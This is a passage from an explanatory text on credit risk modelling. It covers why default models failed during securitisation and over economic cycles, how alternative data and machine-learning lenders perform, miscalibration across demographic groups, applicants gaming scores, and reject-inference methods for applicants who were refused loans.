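The researchers then fitted a default model to the hard information on loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few, and the shortfall grew as securitisation increased. As the theory predicts, the errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and for those with small down payments, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. Their files already contained some of what an interview would otherwise have revealed.

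To test whether a model of low-documentation loans goes wrong simply because the loans are newer than its data, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to the earliest of these loans and tested it on those made in 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low. The errors averaged roughly zero, so the model remained accurate on average over a year or two as long as lenders kept behaving in the same way.

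Average credit scores among subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, but borrowers put less money down, and the share of loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% to 45%. Models could account for those changes because they appeared in the data, but they missed the rise in defaults among borrowers whose recorded data were the same. That rise is the hidden-risk part of the split described earlier. Jiang and colleagues found something similar at a single bank, where recorded characteristics explained very little of the extra delinquency on low-documentation loans.

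Falling house prices can't fully explain why the model predicted too few defaults. A borrower who can't keep up the payments on a house that has gained value can sell it and repay the loan, and falling prices removed that option. But the model was already predicting too few defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. For a stricter test, Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model to more recent loans and also gave it the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after each loan. About half of the prediction error remained.

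That is a demanding test, because no lender knows future house prices when it makes a loan. Investors lost as much from the half that disappeared as from the half that remained. The remaining half still doesn't isolate the effect of the seller's incentive, because prices in one neighbourhood can fall much further than the state average. The kinds of people who applied and the terms they accepted, among other things, also changed over those years.

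### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of the models governments used to plan economic policy. Such models rely on relationships in past data, which depend on how people behaved under past policies. If a new policy gives people a reason to behave differently, those relationships can change, and the model will then predict the policy's effects wrongly. In the standard example, unemployment was low in some periods when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But once firms and workers came to expect the higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared.

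In the lending example, the old data showed a 5% default rate for people with a certain credit score, after a loan officer had turned away the riskiest of them. The low rate was attributed to the credit score but was partly due to the loan officer's screening, so it no longer applied once the screening stopped. As Uday Rajan said in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, "When incentives change, the link between the data and predicted outcomes changes". The link can also change when incentives stay the same, as it did when the lender in the earlier example replaced its branch manager with an app.

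Using a model can itself give lenders a reason to make loans that are riskier than the model predicts. When investors price loans by credit score and loan-to-value ratio, a lender profits from finding borrowers who look good on those two measures, whatever else it knows about them. Rajan and colleagues argue that the same problem arises when regulators base a bank's capital requirement on a statistical estimate of default risk, because the bank then has a reason to choose loans whose risk the estimate understates.

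### Models that failed without private securitisation

If securitisation caused the models to fail, they should have worked again once it stopped. Private companies' securitisation of mortgages collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered more than a decade later. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) examined how default models performed during that time in an FDIC working paper, *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*

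Kiefer and Mayock studied loans on single-family homes made from 2004 to 2016, using a database that has covered between 37% and 70% of the US mortgage market since 2004. Unlike the earlier data, it included safe borrowers as well as risky ones, and loans that lenders had kept. They fitted models to loans from one period, such as a single year, and tested them on loans from other periods. They tried both logistic regression and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They counted a loan as a default if it had a serious problem within 24 months, such as a payment 90 days overdue or the start of foreclosure.

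Both methods could be very inaccurate on loans from other periods, and their performance worsened quickly. This was true after 2008 as well as before. Kiefer and Mayock therefore find the securitisation explanation "unsatisfying".

They suggest that the same recorded data can imply different risks depending on the economy. Suppose someone buys a $200,000 house with a $190,000 loan and loses their job two years later. If the house has gained 10%, they can sell it for $220,000 and repay the lender. If it has lost 20%, it is worth $160,000 and they owe far more than that, so they are likely to default. The original loan-to-value ratio was 95% in both cases, but a model fitted while prices were rising would rate such loans as fairly safe, and one fitted while prices were falling would rate them as dangerous.

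A person who expects house prices to rise may take a larger loan than a cautious person with the same income. Kiefer and Mayock cite survey evidence that homebuyers' expectations roughly matched actual price changes between 2003 and 2006 but differed sharply from them in 2007. Using a long-running survey of American households, they also found that the link between the data lenders record and the later events that trigger default changes over time.

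All of this can happen without adverse selection, because the same people with the same loans would default more often in one period than in another. A model could instead predict too many defaults if a lender fitted it to loans made just before a crash and used it during the recovery.

Their results show that a default model can fail for reasons other than private securitisation, but not that private securitisation was harmless when it was common. The two studies used different loans and different years, and only the first includes the period before the boom. After 2008, lenders still sold many of their loans through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, the government-backed institutions that dominate the market, so they may still have had less reason to care about anything those buyers couldn't see. Lenders also became much stricter after the crash, which would have changed the hidden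 mix of borrowers at a given credit score, probably for the better.

If house prices alone had caused the errors, the old model should have done well on loans from the early boom, but Rajan and colleagues found that it was already predicting too few defaults. The collapse in prices more easily explains how bad the errors became later. Kiefer and Mayock cite a 2012 study by An and colleagues, who fitted a model to subprime loans made in 2003 and found that it predicted about 40% too few defaults on loans made in 2006. With an error of that size, a lender that forecast a 5% default rate would see an actual rate of 8.3%, enough to wipe out the profit in the break-even example.

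Kiefer and Mayock also fitted the models to a mixture of good and bad years. This generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest. A lender can't use this approach for a new product that has existed only in good years.

### Lending by machine learning after the pandemic

Lenders that used machine learning to approve personal loans in 2021 and 2022 faced a similar problem. During the pandemic, the US government sent most households several relief payments, the last of them in 2021, and many people could postpone payments on other debts. Borrowers who would normally have defaulted could keep up with their payments. Starting in March 2022, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to over 5% in little more than a year, and rising prices strained household budgets.

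Suppose a lender fitted its model to repayment records from the relief period, when 4% of borrowers defaulted, and 9% of its next borrowers default. The five-point forecast error could be mistaken for severe adverse selection, but if the original borrowers would have defaulted at a rate of 7% without the relief, three of those points are due to the relief rather than to who applied. Higher living costs might explain some of the other two. Only the remainder could be adverse selection, or moral hazard if the new loans had harsher terms.

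Relief could also have distorted the credit records. People who used the money to pay off their credit cards got better scores, so an applicant with a score of 680 in 2021 might have had 650 in an ordinary year. When the money ran out, that person would have been riskier than the score suggested. In the lender's data, this would look exactly like a rise in hidden risk, although the applicant had concealed nothing and might have applied to the same lender anyway.

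Rising interest rates make it even harder to separate the effects of the economy from those of adverse selection, because higher rates can themselves cause adverse selection. A lender that pays more for its own funds may charge its customers more and so lose some of the safer ones. Its default rate then rises because the remaining borrowers are riskier on average. Comparing the new loans with the lender's older ones over the same months would remove the economy's direct effect on borrowers, but the estimate of selection would still include this indirect effect.

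## Do more data and stronger models solve the problem?

More data can narrow the gap between what applicants know about their own risk and what the lender knows. For example, a lender that can see an applicant's bank balance hit zero a week before every payday can distinguish that applicant from someone with the same credit score and three months of savings. A stronger model can also help by finding patterns in data the lender already has.

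In the steady-and-strained example, the new pool has 1,000 applicants who share a credit score. 600 are steady (a 3% chance of default) and 400 are strained (20%), and a lender that approves them all loses about $11 per $1,000. Suppose the lender also looks at their bank accounts, where a warning sign appears for 70% of strained applicants and 10% of steady ones. It fits a model to its old borrowers, 90% of whom were steady, and gets these results on the new pool.

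| Bank account | Share of applicants | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate | Profit per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 66% | 3.6% | 6.1% | $16 |
| Warning sign | 34% | 10.4% | 17.0% | −$62 |

The lender refuses everyone with a warning sign, because their rate of 10.4% is above the break-even rate of 8.3%. It earns $16 per $1,000 on the rest, and can now make money until strained applicants exceed 58% of the pool, up from 31%. But its forecast is still too low, because some strained applicants show no warning sign and the new product attracted more of them than the old one did.

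### Better ranking, better calibration and more profit

When a lender says it has a better model, it could mean that the model ranks applicants more accurately, that its predictions match the default rates of newly approved borrowers, or that the loans earn a profit. Each of these can be true without the others.

In the example above, the bank data improves the ranking. The old model could not rank people with this credit score, so its AUC among them was 0.5. Adding the bank data raises the AUC to 0.60 on the old borrowers and 0.64 on the new applicants. The calibration is still poor, since the forecast default rate among approved borrowers is 3.6% and the actual rate is 6.1%. The loans are profitable, although they earn less than half of the $34 per $1,000 that the lender expected.

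A new model can also leave the lender worse off. Suppose it approves 900 people whom the old model would have approved and 100 whom it would have refused. The new model predicts a default rate of 5% for the 900 and 7% for the 100, and the actual rates are 4.5% and 11.5%. It ranks the two groups correctly, and its overall calibration is perfect, with 52 defaults forecast and 52 observed. But the lender loses about $23 on each $1,000 lent to the newly approved people, so it would have made more money with the old model. The loss is hard to see in an average over all borrowers because the newly approved are a small minority.

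### Looking beyond the credit file

Alternative data is any information about an applicant that a traditional credit file leaves out, such as bank transactions, education, job history or the device used to apply. The German furniture shop's records of whether customers used phones or desktop computers are an example.

Bank transactions have become a popular source of extra data. PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026) reports that the data company Plaid says its LendScore predicts 25% better than traditional credit data alone. Plaid is describing its own product, and the figure is most naturally read as a claim about how well the score ranks borrowers, not about calibration or profit.

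Asking for bank data can change who applies. Applicants with troubled accounts have the most reason to refuse, so a lender that makes sharing optional may learn a lot about its safe applicants and little about its risky ones. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants above declined to share, and 80 of them were strained, those 100 would default at a rate of 16.6%. The lender could treat refusal as a warning sign, but it would then also lose steady applicants who value their privacy. In practice the problem may be small. PYMNTS reports that the lender Personify extended its collection of bank data to more than 90% of applicants with little effect on the share who took a loan.

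### The "invisible primes"

The most detailed evidence that alternative data can find good borrowers comes from Upstart, a US online lending platform. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) is based on Upstart's records of both funded and rejected applications. Carmichael worked at Upstart, though the agreement with the company was designed to keep the research independent. The industry calls borrowers with good credit "prime", and the study uses "invisible primes" for people who are likely to repay despite low credit scores and short credit histories.

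To test whether Upstart approved people whom other lenders would refuse, the researchers used a comparison model to represent those lenders. Upstart had developed it with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, for regulatory reporting. It was a logistic regression without the alternative data, whereas Upstart's own model was a random forest that used education and employment history, among other things. The researchers also tried a simpler model from a bank with about $200 billion of assets.

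The comparison model would have rejected about 25% of the borrowers with credit scores below 660 whom Upstart funded. For those below 640, the study puts the chance of rejection at 70%. (Its abstract calls this a "70% higher probability", which is a different claim.) The comparison model would also have charged the low-score borrowers significantly higher interest rates. Above 740, the two models approved people at similar rates. The bank's simpler model would have rejected everyone below 660, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which traditional lender Upstart is compared with.

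To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, Di Maggio and colleagues added the alternative data to the traditional logistic regression and compared the AUCs of all three models. About two thirds of the gain in AUC came from the data and one third from the more sophisticated method. With invented numbers, if the traditional model had an AUC of 0.60 and Upstart's had 0.69, adding the data alone would have raised the traditional model's AUC to 0.66. A bank with an old-fashioned model could get most of the benefit by collecting more information. But the split only describes how well the models rank borrowers, and it could have been different if the researchers had changed the method before adding the data.

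Credit scores below 700 had no relationship with default among Upstart's borrowers, although scores did predict default on credit cards and mortgages. This may be partly because of how Upstart chose its borrowers. Suppose someone with a score of 600 gets a loan only when their job and education look good, while someone with a score of 690 gets one more easily. The two groups could then default equally often even if scores predict default among applicants in general. The researchers report that their results also hold among rejected applicants, which makes it less likely that selection is the full explanation.

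Di Maggio and colleagues also found that applicants whom Upstart rejected, but who borrowed elsewhere, were more likely to default on their debts than those Upstart funded. This was true even among applicants with high credit scores, so the alternative data may identify risky borrowers whom credit scores miss, as well as safe ones. But the rejected applicants may have received loans with harsher terms, which could have caused some of the difference.

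Better information doesn't help every borrower. People whom only the traditional model would have accepted tended to be older and have longer credit histories, and they were less likely to have gone to college.

To assess profit, the study used the internal rate of return, the annual return on the money lent, allowing for when each repayment arrives. Loans to people with low credit scores returned no less than other loans, and later groups of loans did better than earlier ones. This is much stronger evidence than a higher AUC, because it comes from money that borrowers repaid. But it still doesn't quite measure profit on the newly approved. About three quarters of the borrowers below 660 would have passed the comparison model too, so an average for low-score borrowers partly describes people a traditional lender would have served. Upstart also made more than $3 billion of loans in the year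 to March 2020, and many of those borrowers were repaying while pandemic relief held defaults down.

### Affirm's model and other transformers

Suppose two people have each missed four payments. One missed them during a bad year and has paid on time since, while the other has just started missing payments. A model that uses only the number of missed payments predicts the same chance of default for both. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) uses a pair like this to explain a new model at Affirm, a US company that offers shoppers loans at checkout.

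Affirm's model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Transformers are good at learning from sequences, and this one learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. It was live at US checkouts by 17 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). A modeller can get some of the same advantage by giving a logistic regression measures such as the date of the last missed payment, but has to think of each one in advance. A transformer can find combinations that nobody thought of.

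In January, before the new model, Affirm (2026) announced that it had added account balances and cash-flow trends to the information it used. If its results improve over the year, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the new model and how much to the new data, unless Affirm tests them separately as Di Maggio and colleagues did.

Affirm's main reported result is that the transformer approves people whom its earlier models would have declined, including some with no FICO score. The comparison uses live applicants but measures approvals rather than repayment, and a model could approve more people simply by underestimating their risk. Judging the extra approvals requires repayment data, and a loan made on the day of the September announcement could not have been 90 days overdue by the start of December.

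Affirm's president, Libor Michalek, wrote in *Affirm's underwriting approach and advantage* that the company's delinquency rates were consistently three to four times lower than those on traditional credit cards. The comparison predates the transformer, and some of the difference could come from how the two products work or who uses them. Affirm makes a new decision about each purchase, while a card company sets a limit that a customer can draw on months later, even after losing a job.

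Nubank, a digital bank founded in Brazil, has a similar model. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) tested it on past data and found a 1.25% improvement in AUC over a method based on decision trees. If that is a relative gain, an AUC of 0.700 would become about 0.709. The improvement is three times the gain from a typical model launch that leads to a significant business outcome. Nubank has more than 100 million customers, so a slightly better ranking can be worth a lot.

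Making a model larger may not help much if its data lack the relevant information. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, describes PRAGMA, a family of transformers trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people. When PRAGMA had to predict whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, its improvement was modest and hardly changed across a hundredfold increase in model size. Predicting default is a different task and might benefit more from size, but even a larger model can't use banking data to detect a layoff notice that hasn't yet affected the applicant's account.

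A better comparison would assign applicants at random to the old and new models and wait to see the losses under each. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a similar test on card and other payments at the payments company Ant International. Between June and October 2026, the company randomly divided about 28.2 million transactions equally among a new model and two alternatives, and measured the money lost under each as a share of the money paid. A lender could do the same with loans, though it would have to wait longer for the results. The test would show which model loses less on current applicants, but not how the applicants would change once the lender used the new model for everyone and people heard that it approved borrowers whom other lenders refuse.

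### When a model is wrong about particular groups

The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited used traditional and non-traditional data and automated all its approval and pricing decisions, but its model still seems to have made systematic errors. The researchers studied 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The lender would not give them its risk scores, so they rebuilt the model and compared its predictions with what borrowers did.

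The rebuilt model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. It was well calibrated for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. The lender could not legally ask about race or gender, so the researchers inferred probabilities from borrowers' names and, for race, where they lived. To check the lender's actual model, the researchers compared people who paid the same interest rate, which should reflect the lender's view of their risk. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

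These errors affected the returns. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups, and loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. But the lender had aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest.

Errors in opposite directions can look harmless because they cancel out in the average. Suppose a lender offers $1,000 loans to 1,000 borrowers and predicts a 5% chance of default for each, but half have a 3% chance and half have a 7% chance. On the usual terms, it earns $38.40 per loan from the safer half and $9.60 from the riskier half, which averages out to the $24 it expected. Then a rival with a better model offers the safer half a lower rate, and 250 of them leave. The lender's profit falls from $24,000 to $14,400, even though its own model, prices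 and approval rules haven't changed.

Near the cut-off, the lender's accounts also show losses from mistaken approvals but not the profit missed through mistaken refusals. If the lender approves someone with a 10% chance of default because it predicted 7%, it loses $12 on average per $1,000 and will eventually notice. If it refuses someone with a 7% chance because it predicted 9%, it gives up an average profit of $9.60 per $1,000, which its accounts never record.

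Giving the model race and gender would have fixed the calibration for every group in the audit, but US law forbids using them. It would also have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raised it by 1.5 points for women. The AUC would have risen only from 0.665 to 0.667, so it reflected almost none of the miscalibration.

The audit couldn't establish why the errors arose, but it raises the possibility that people with the same recorded finances differ in whether friends and family can help them through a bad month. If so, the lender had plenty of data but lacked information about this support, which affected repayment. Di Maggio and colleagues found a similar pattern at Upstart, where borrowers with advanced degrees or salaried jobs brought higher returns than others with the same credit score. Upstart's model used education and employment, but the company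 may still have charged these borrowers more than their risk justified.

### When applicants learn what the lender rewards

Once people know what a lender looks for, some will try to supply it. Suppose the warning sign in the earlier example is a low bank balance, and half of the strained applicants who would have triggered it learn this and borrow from a friend for a few days before they apply. The warning sign then identifies only 35% of strained applicants, and approved borrowers default at a rate of 8.5%. The lender, which had gone from a loss to a profit by using the bank data, again loses money, about $1 per $1,000.

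This differs from adverse selection because the same people apply and only their data changes. It also differs from real improvement, as when an applicant pays off a credit card to get a better score, and so has less debt and may well be safer. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer before ordering furniture doesn't make an applicant safer. Alternative data may be especially vulnerable if it includes many signals like device type, which predict repayment but do little to cause it.

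Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, propose building the manipulation into the model. Suppose a score gives weight β to some behaviour x, such as the number of calls a person makes, and each extra point is worth one unit of money to the applicant. A person who would naturally choose x̄ can change to x at a cost of (c/2)(x − x̄)², so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The person keeps going until one more unit of x costs as much as it gains, which happens at

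x = x̄ + β/c.

With a weight of 6, someone whose c is 3 raises x by 2, and someone whose c is 1 raises it by 6. If everyone had the same c, the lender could subtract the inflation. When c differs between people, the score partly measures who is good at gaming it. Doubling the weight on a useful behaviour also doubles how much people game it.

An ordinary model chooses β to fit the data as people behaved before they had any reason to change. The proposed method chooses β to predict well after they respond. With y as the outcome to predict, and leaving out the constant, it minimises

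Σ (yᵢ − β(x̄ᵢ + β/cᵢ))².

This generally puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake, even if they were excellent predictors in the old data.

To test this, the researchers ran a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders score people from their phone use. They built a smartphone app that imitated these lenders' apps, and paid participants randomly chosen rewards for changing certain habits, to measure how hard each habit was to change. They then paid people according to scores from the ordinary and the manipulation-aware models, and told some of them how the scores worked. When people knew how the scores worked, the manipulation-aware models predicted better than the ordinary ones.

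The participants received small payments, not loans, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about default or profit. Someone who badly needs a large loan might try much harder to game the rule. A lender would also have to keep measuring how hard the rule is to game, since that changes as people share tricks. Finally, the method predicts how a given group of people will respond to a rule, but a real lender's rule also affects who applies.

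Generative AI probably makes some kinds of manipulation easier, which lowers c in the formula for anything the applicant writes or uploads. An applicant can ask a chatbot for a convincing account of why they need the money, a polished business plan or a fake payslip. It isn't clear how many loan applicants already do this, or how much it has cost lenders. Small-business lenders had trouble with documents anyway. In a survey that PYMNTS reports, 57% of lenders named inaccurate or incomplete business records as their top difficulty in judging applications.

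Data that a lender gets directly from a bank are harder to invent, because the applicant never handles them. But applicants can still stage the transactions that the bank records, for example by having a relative send the same sum every month so that it looks like wages. That takes months of planning, and a model that uses a long account history will catch more of it than one that uses only last week's balance. The model that uses a long history will also turn away some honest people who have only just opened an account.

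## Can statistics make up for the applicants who never got a loan?

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem, because the records contain outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors never observe the outcome for some patients.

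Lenders use reject inference, a family of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The FDIC describes it as part of the usual procedure for building a credit card model.

### Why refused applicants differ from approved ones

Refused applicants may be more likely to default than approved applicants with the same recorded data, so a lender can't safely assume that both groups would repay equally often. Suppose 1,000 people with the same score apply at a branch. Of these, 800 are financially steady, each with a 3% chance of default, and 200 are financially strained, each with a 20% chance. After meeting them all, the manager approves 720 of the steady applicants and 80 of the strained ones. The expected default rate is then 4.7% among approved applicants, but would have been 13.2% among refused applicants if they had received loans.

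Of the approved applicants, 4.7% default. Of the 200 people the manager refused, 120 were strained, and 13.2% of the 200 would have defaulted. The default rate for all applicants is 6.4%, but the lender's records show only the 4.7%.

The guess would have been right if the manager had used only the recorded data. Statisticians would then call the outcomes "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded data x, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. The name is confusing because approval may still follow a strict rule. If approval is related to repayment even among people with the same x, the outcomes are "missing not at random". Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe this as an omitted-variable problem, because something absent from the model affects both approval and repayment.

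A lender that automates every decision and keeps all the data it used can reasonably assume the first case. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the second. Staff may refuse someone with a court judgment for debt despite a good score, or a new privacy rule may stop the lender from using data that influenced its old decisions. The paper adds that lenders can rarely tell which case they are in, because they would need the unrecorded factors to find out.

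### Extrapolation

The simplest form of reject inference is to fit a model to approved applicants and use it to score the refused ones. Some lenders then label each refused applicant good or bad by comparing the score with a cut-off, add them to the data and fit the model again. This method assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that the model's formula still holds for people unlike any it was fitted to. But an ordinary logistic regression needs no correction when both assumptions are true. If outcomes are not missing at random, the new labels repeat the original model's error. In the branch example, the model would give the refused applicants a 4.7% chance of default instead of 13.2%.

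Scores for refused applicants are easy to over-interpret. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, a model fitted to approved firms rated 256 of 264 refused firms as high risk and none as low risk. This shows only that the model's ratings matched the earlier decisions, because nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The study nevertheless takes it as a sign that the refusals reflected real credit risk.

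Parcelling allows for refused applicants being riskier than approved ones with similar scores. The modeller sorts all applicants into score bands, finds the default rate among approved applicants in each band, and multiplies it by a chosen factor to estimate the rate for refused ones. If 5% of approved applicants in a band defaulted and the modeller doubles the rate, they label a random 10% of the refused applicants in that band "bad". This works if the factor is right, but in the branch example it would have to be 2.8, which the modeller couldn't work out from the loan records.

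### Reweighting by the chance of approval

A modeller can also leave out the refused applicants and use similar approved applicants to represent them. Each approved applicant counts as 1/π(x) people, where π(x) is the chance of approval for someone with recorded data x.

Suppose a lender approves 400 of 500 applicants with high scores, and 3% of those approved default. It also approves 100 of 500 applicants with low scores, and 10% of those approved default. The default rate among all approved applicants is 4.4%. If each approved high scorer is given a weight of 1.25 and each approved low scorer a weight of 5, the estimated default rate for all 1,000 applicants is 6.5%.

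The method again requires outcomes to be missing at random. If the refused low scorers would have defaulted at 20%, the true rate for all applicants is 10.5%. Like reweighting for covariate shift, the method also can't represent people the lender always refused, for whom π(x) is zero.

### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman proposed a correction in 1979 for outcomes that are missing not at random. It models approval and default together:

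approved if a + u > 0,

default if b + e > 0.

Here a and b depend on recorded data, while u and e stand for everything unrecorded. The method assumes that u and e follow bell curves with correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, the unrecorded factors that helped people get approved also made them less likely to default, as with the branch manager's hunches.

The modeller first fits the approval equation to all applicants. Among those approved, the average value of u is φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a and Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the left of a. This average is 0.2 for applicants who had a 90% chance of approval and 1.4 for those who had a 20% chance. It is higher for the second group because someone approved despite low odds probably had something in their favour that isn't in the records. The modeller adds this average to the default equation as an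 extra variable, and its coefficient gives an estimate of ρ. When the outcome is yes-or-no, as with default, statisticians often fit both equations at once, using a version of the method called bivariate probit.

In practice the method also needs something that affects approval but not default, such as the strictness of the loan officer who happened to get the file. Without it, the correction depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption. Kozodoi and colleagues found in simulations that Heckman's method did very badly when approvals closely followed an accurate score, and did best when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the score's decisions.

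### Shadow variables

Conversely, a shadow variable is related to default but, given default and the other data, is unrelated to approval.

Suppose such a variable splits 2,000 otherwise identical applicants into two groups of 1,000. In the first group, the lender approved 720 people who repaid and 40 who defaulted. In the second, it approved 560 who repaid and 120 who defaulted. Let g be the share of good applicants it approved and b the share of bad ones. Both shares are the same in the two groups, because the shadow variable doesn't affect approval, so

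720/g + 40/b = 1,000,

560/g + 120/b = 1,000.

The solution is g = 80% and b = 40%. The 160 approved applicants who defaulted therefore represent 400 bad applicants. Without any repayment data on refused applicants, the lender has learned that the default rate for all applicants would be 20%, compared with 11% among those approved.

The method is unreliable if the variable barely predicts default, because the two equations are then almost the same. Suppose the true default rates in the two groups are 19% and 21%. Among approved applicants, 648 repaid and 76 defaulted in the first group, while 632 repaid and 84 defaulted in the second. The equations still give 20% for all applicants. But if two more people in the first group had defaulted and two fewer in the second, the answer would be 27%. With four instead of two, it would be 100%. Differences of that size often happen by chance.

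### A German bank's 9,780 applications

In 2013 Bücker and two colleagues published a study of a German bank that had recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. They estimated a correction for the refused applicants, using months at the current address as the shadow variable because it was the weakest predictor of acceptance.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reproduced that analysis and checked whether the variable also predicted default. It scored 0.33 on a scale where a useful variable should score at least 10. A variable with no connection to default would score higher than 0.33 more than half the time.

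The 2013 estimate implied that a good applicant's odds of acceptance were about 939 times those of a bad applicant with the same recorded data. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and Bücker doesn't claim that even this range is wide enough. At the low end, the bank could hardly tell good applicants from bad beyond what the recorded data showed, and at the high end it almost never made a mistake. The data fit both, so they can't determine how large the correction should be.

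None of the bank's other 12 recorded characteristics would have worked either. Of the 13, only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker proves that this conflict is inherent in scorecards designed to predict default, because they use any characteristic that helps them do so, and whatever they use affects approval. A characteristic that only partly influences the score is no better. The same check on 1.84 million LendingClub applications from 2014 found no usable shadow variable among six characteristics.

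There may be exceptions. If the youngest and oldest applicants are both riskier, but the scorecard can only add points steadily with age, the U-shaped part of the relationship between age and default could serve as a shadow variable. But to find it, the modeller would have to know something about default that the scorecard doesn't capture.

Reweighting does little better on these data. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few borrowers have to represent many applicants. One borrower counts as 307 applicants, and the 4,000 loans carry about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

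### Worst-case bounds

A lender can instead work out how high or low the default rate could be. If it approves a share A of applicants and a share d of those default, the rate for all applicants lies between

A × d and A × d + (1 − A).

If a lender approves 60% of applicants and 5% of those default, the default rate for all applicants is between 3% and 43%. The lower figure assumes that every refused applicant would have repaid, and the upper one that every refused applicant would have defaulted. On the terms of the break-even example, lending to everyone could result in anything from a profit of $38 per $1,000 to a loss of $250. For the German bank, the default rate for all applicants is between 1.7% and 60.8%. More data of the same kind won't narrow these ranges.

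Approved applicants who turn the loan down have no repayment record either. If the online lender with a take-up of 14.7% approved 60% of applicants, it would have repayment records for fewer than 9% of them. If 5% of those borrowers defaulted, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 0.4% to 91.6%.

The bounds become useful if the lender is willing to limit how different the refused applicants could be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with a number Γ. At the same recorded data, the odds of default among people with unknown outcomes can be at most Γ times the odds among people with known outcomes, and at least 1/Γ times. If p is the known default rate, the unknown one lies between

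p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

Suppose all the applicants in the 60% example have the same recorded data. With Γ = 2, between 2.6% and 9.5% of refused applicants would default, and the range for all applicants shrinks from 3%–43% to 4.0%–6.8%. With Γ = 3, the range for all applicants is 3.7%–8.5%, which just includes the break-even rate of 8.3%. Γ has to be chosen using information from outside the data. In the branch example, the true odds ratio was about 3.1.

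Bücker applied a similar limit to the German bank's existing customers, assuming that a good applicant was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded data. Nine coefficients in the bank's default model had looked statistically significant among accepted customers. Under this assumption, only one was still clearly positive or negative at the 95% level, and it showed that applicants in the worst credit bureau class were less likely to repay.

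### LendingClub's missing outcomes

Mansouri used 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012. Only 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. Another 180,903 came from applicants with recorded credit scores below 660, and LendingClub had made no loans to that group.

The study compared three default models by the size of the errors in their worst 5% of predictions. A logistic regression that counted each default twice did best among people who got loans. The study then estimated the errors for all applicants, assuming that refused applicants default at the same rate as borrowers with the same recorded data. On this estimate, the logistic regression came last and a method based on decision trees came first.

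This shows that a lender could choose the wrong model by comparing models only on its own borrowers. It doesn't prove that the tree-based model was better, because the estimates for people below 660 are entirely extrapolated.

In a second test, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of them so that Γ equaled 3. An analyst who assumed that the hidden loans were like the visible ones (Γ = 1) would have named one model as better in all 120 comparisons and been wrong in 16. With the correct Γ, the method identified the better model in 37 of the 60 comparisons that used the worst 5% of predictions and left the other 23 undecided.

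### Where correction has helped

Researchers still disagree about whether reject inference is worth using. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains. Most studies can't settle the question because they test their methods on approved applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues had a much better test, because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally refuse. Of these, 66% went at least three months overdue, compared with 39% of its normally approved borrowers. The table shows how models built with different corrections performed on the random group. The last column is the default rate among the applicants each model rated safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

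| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Label them by a score cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

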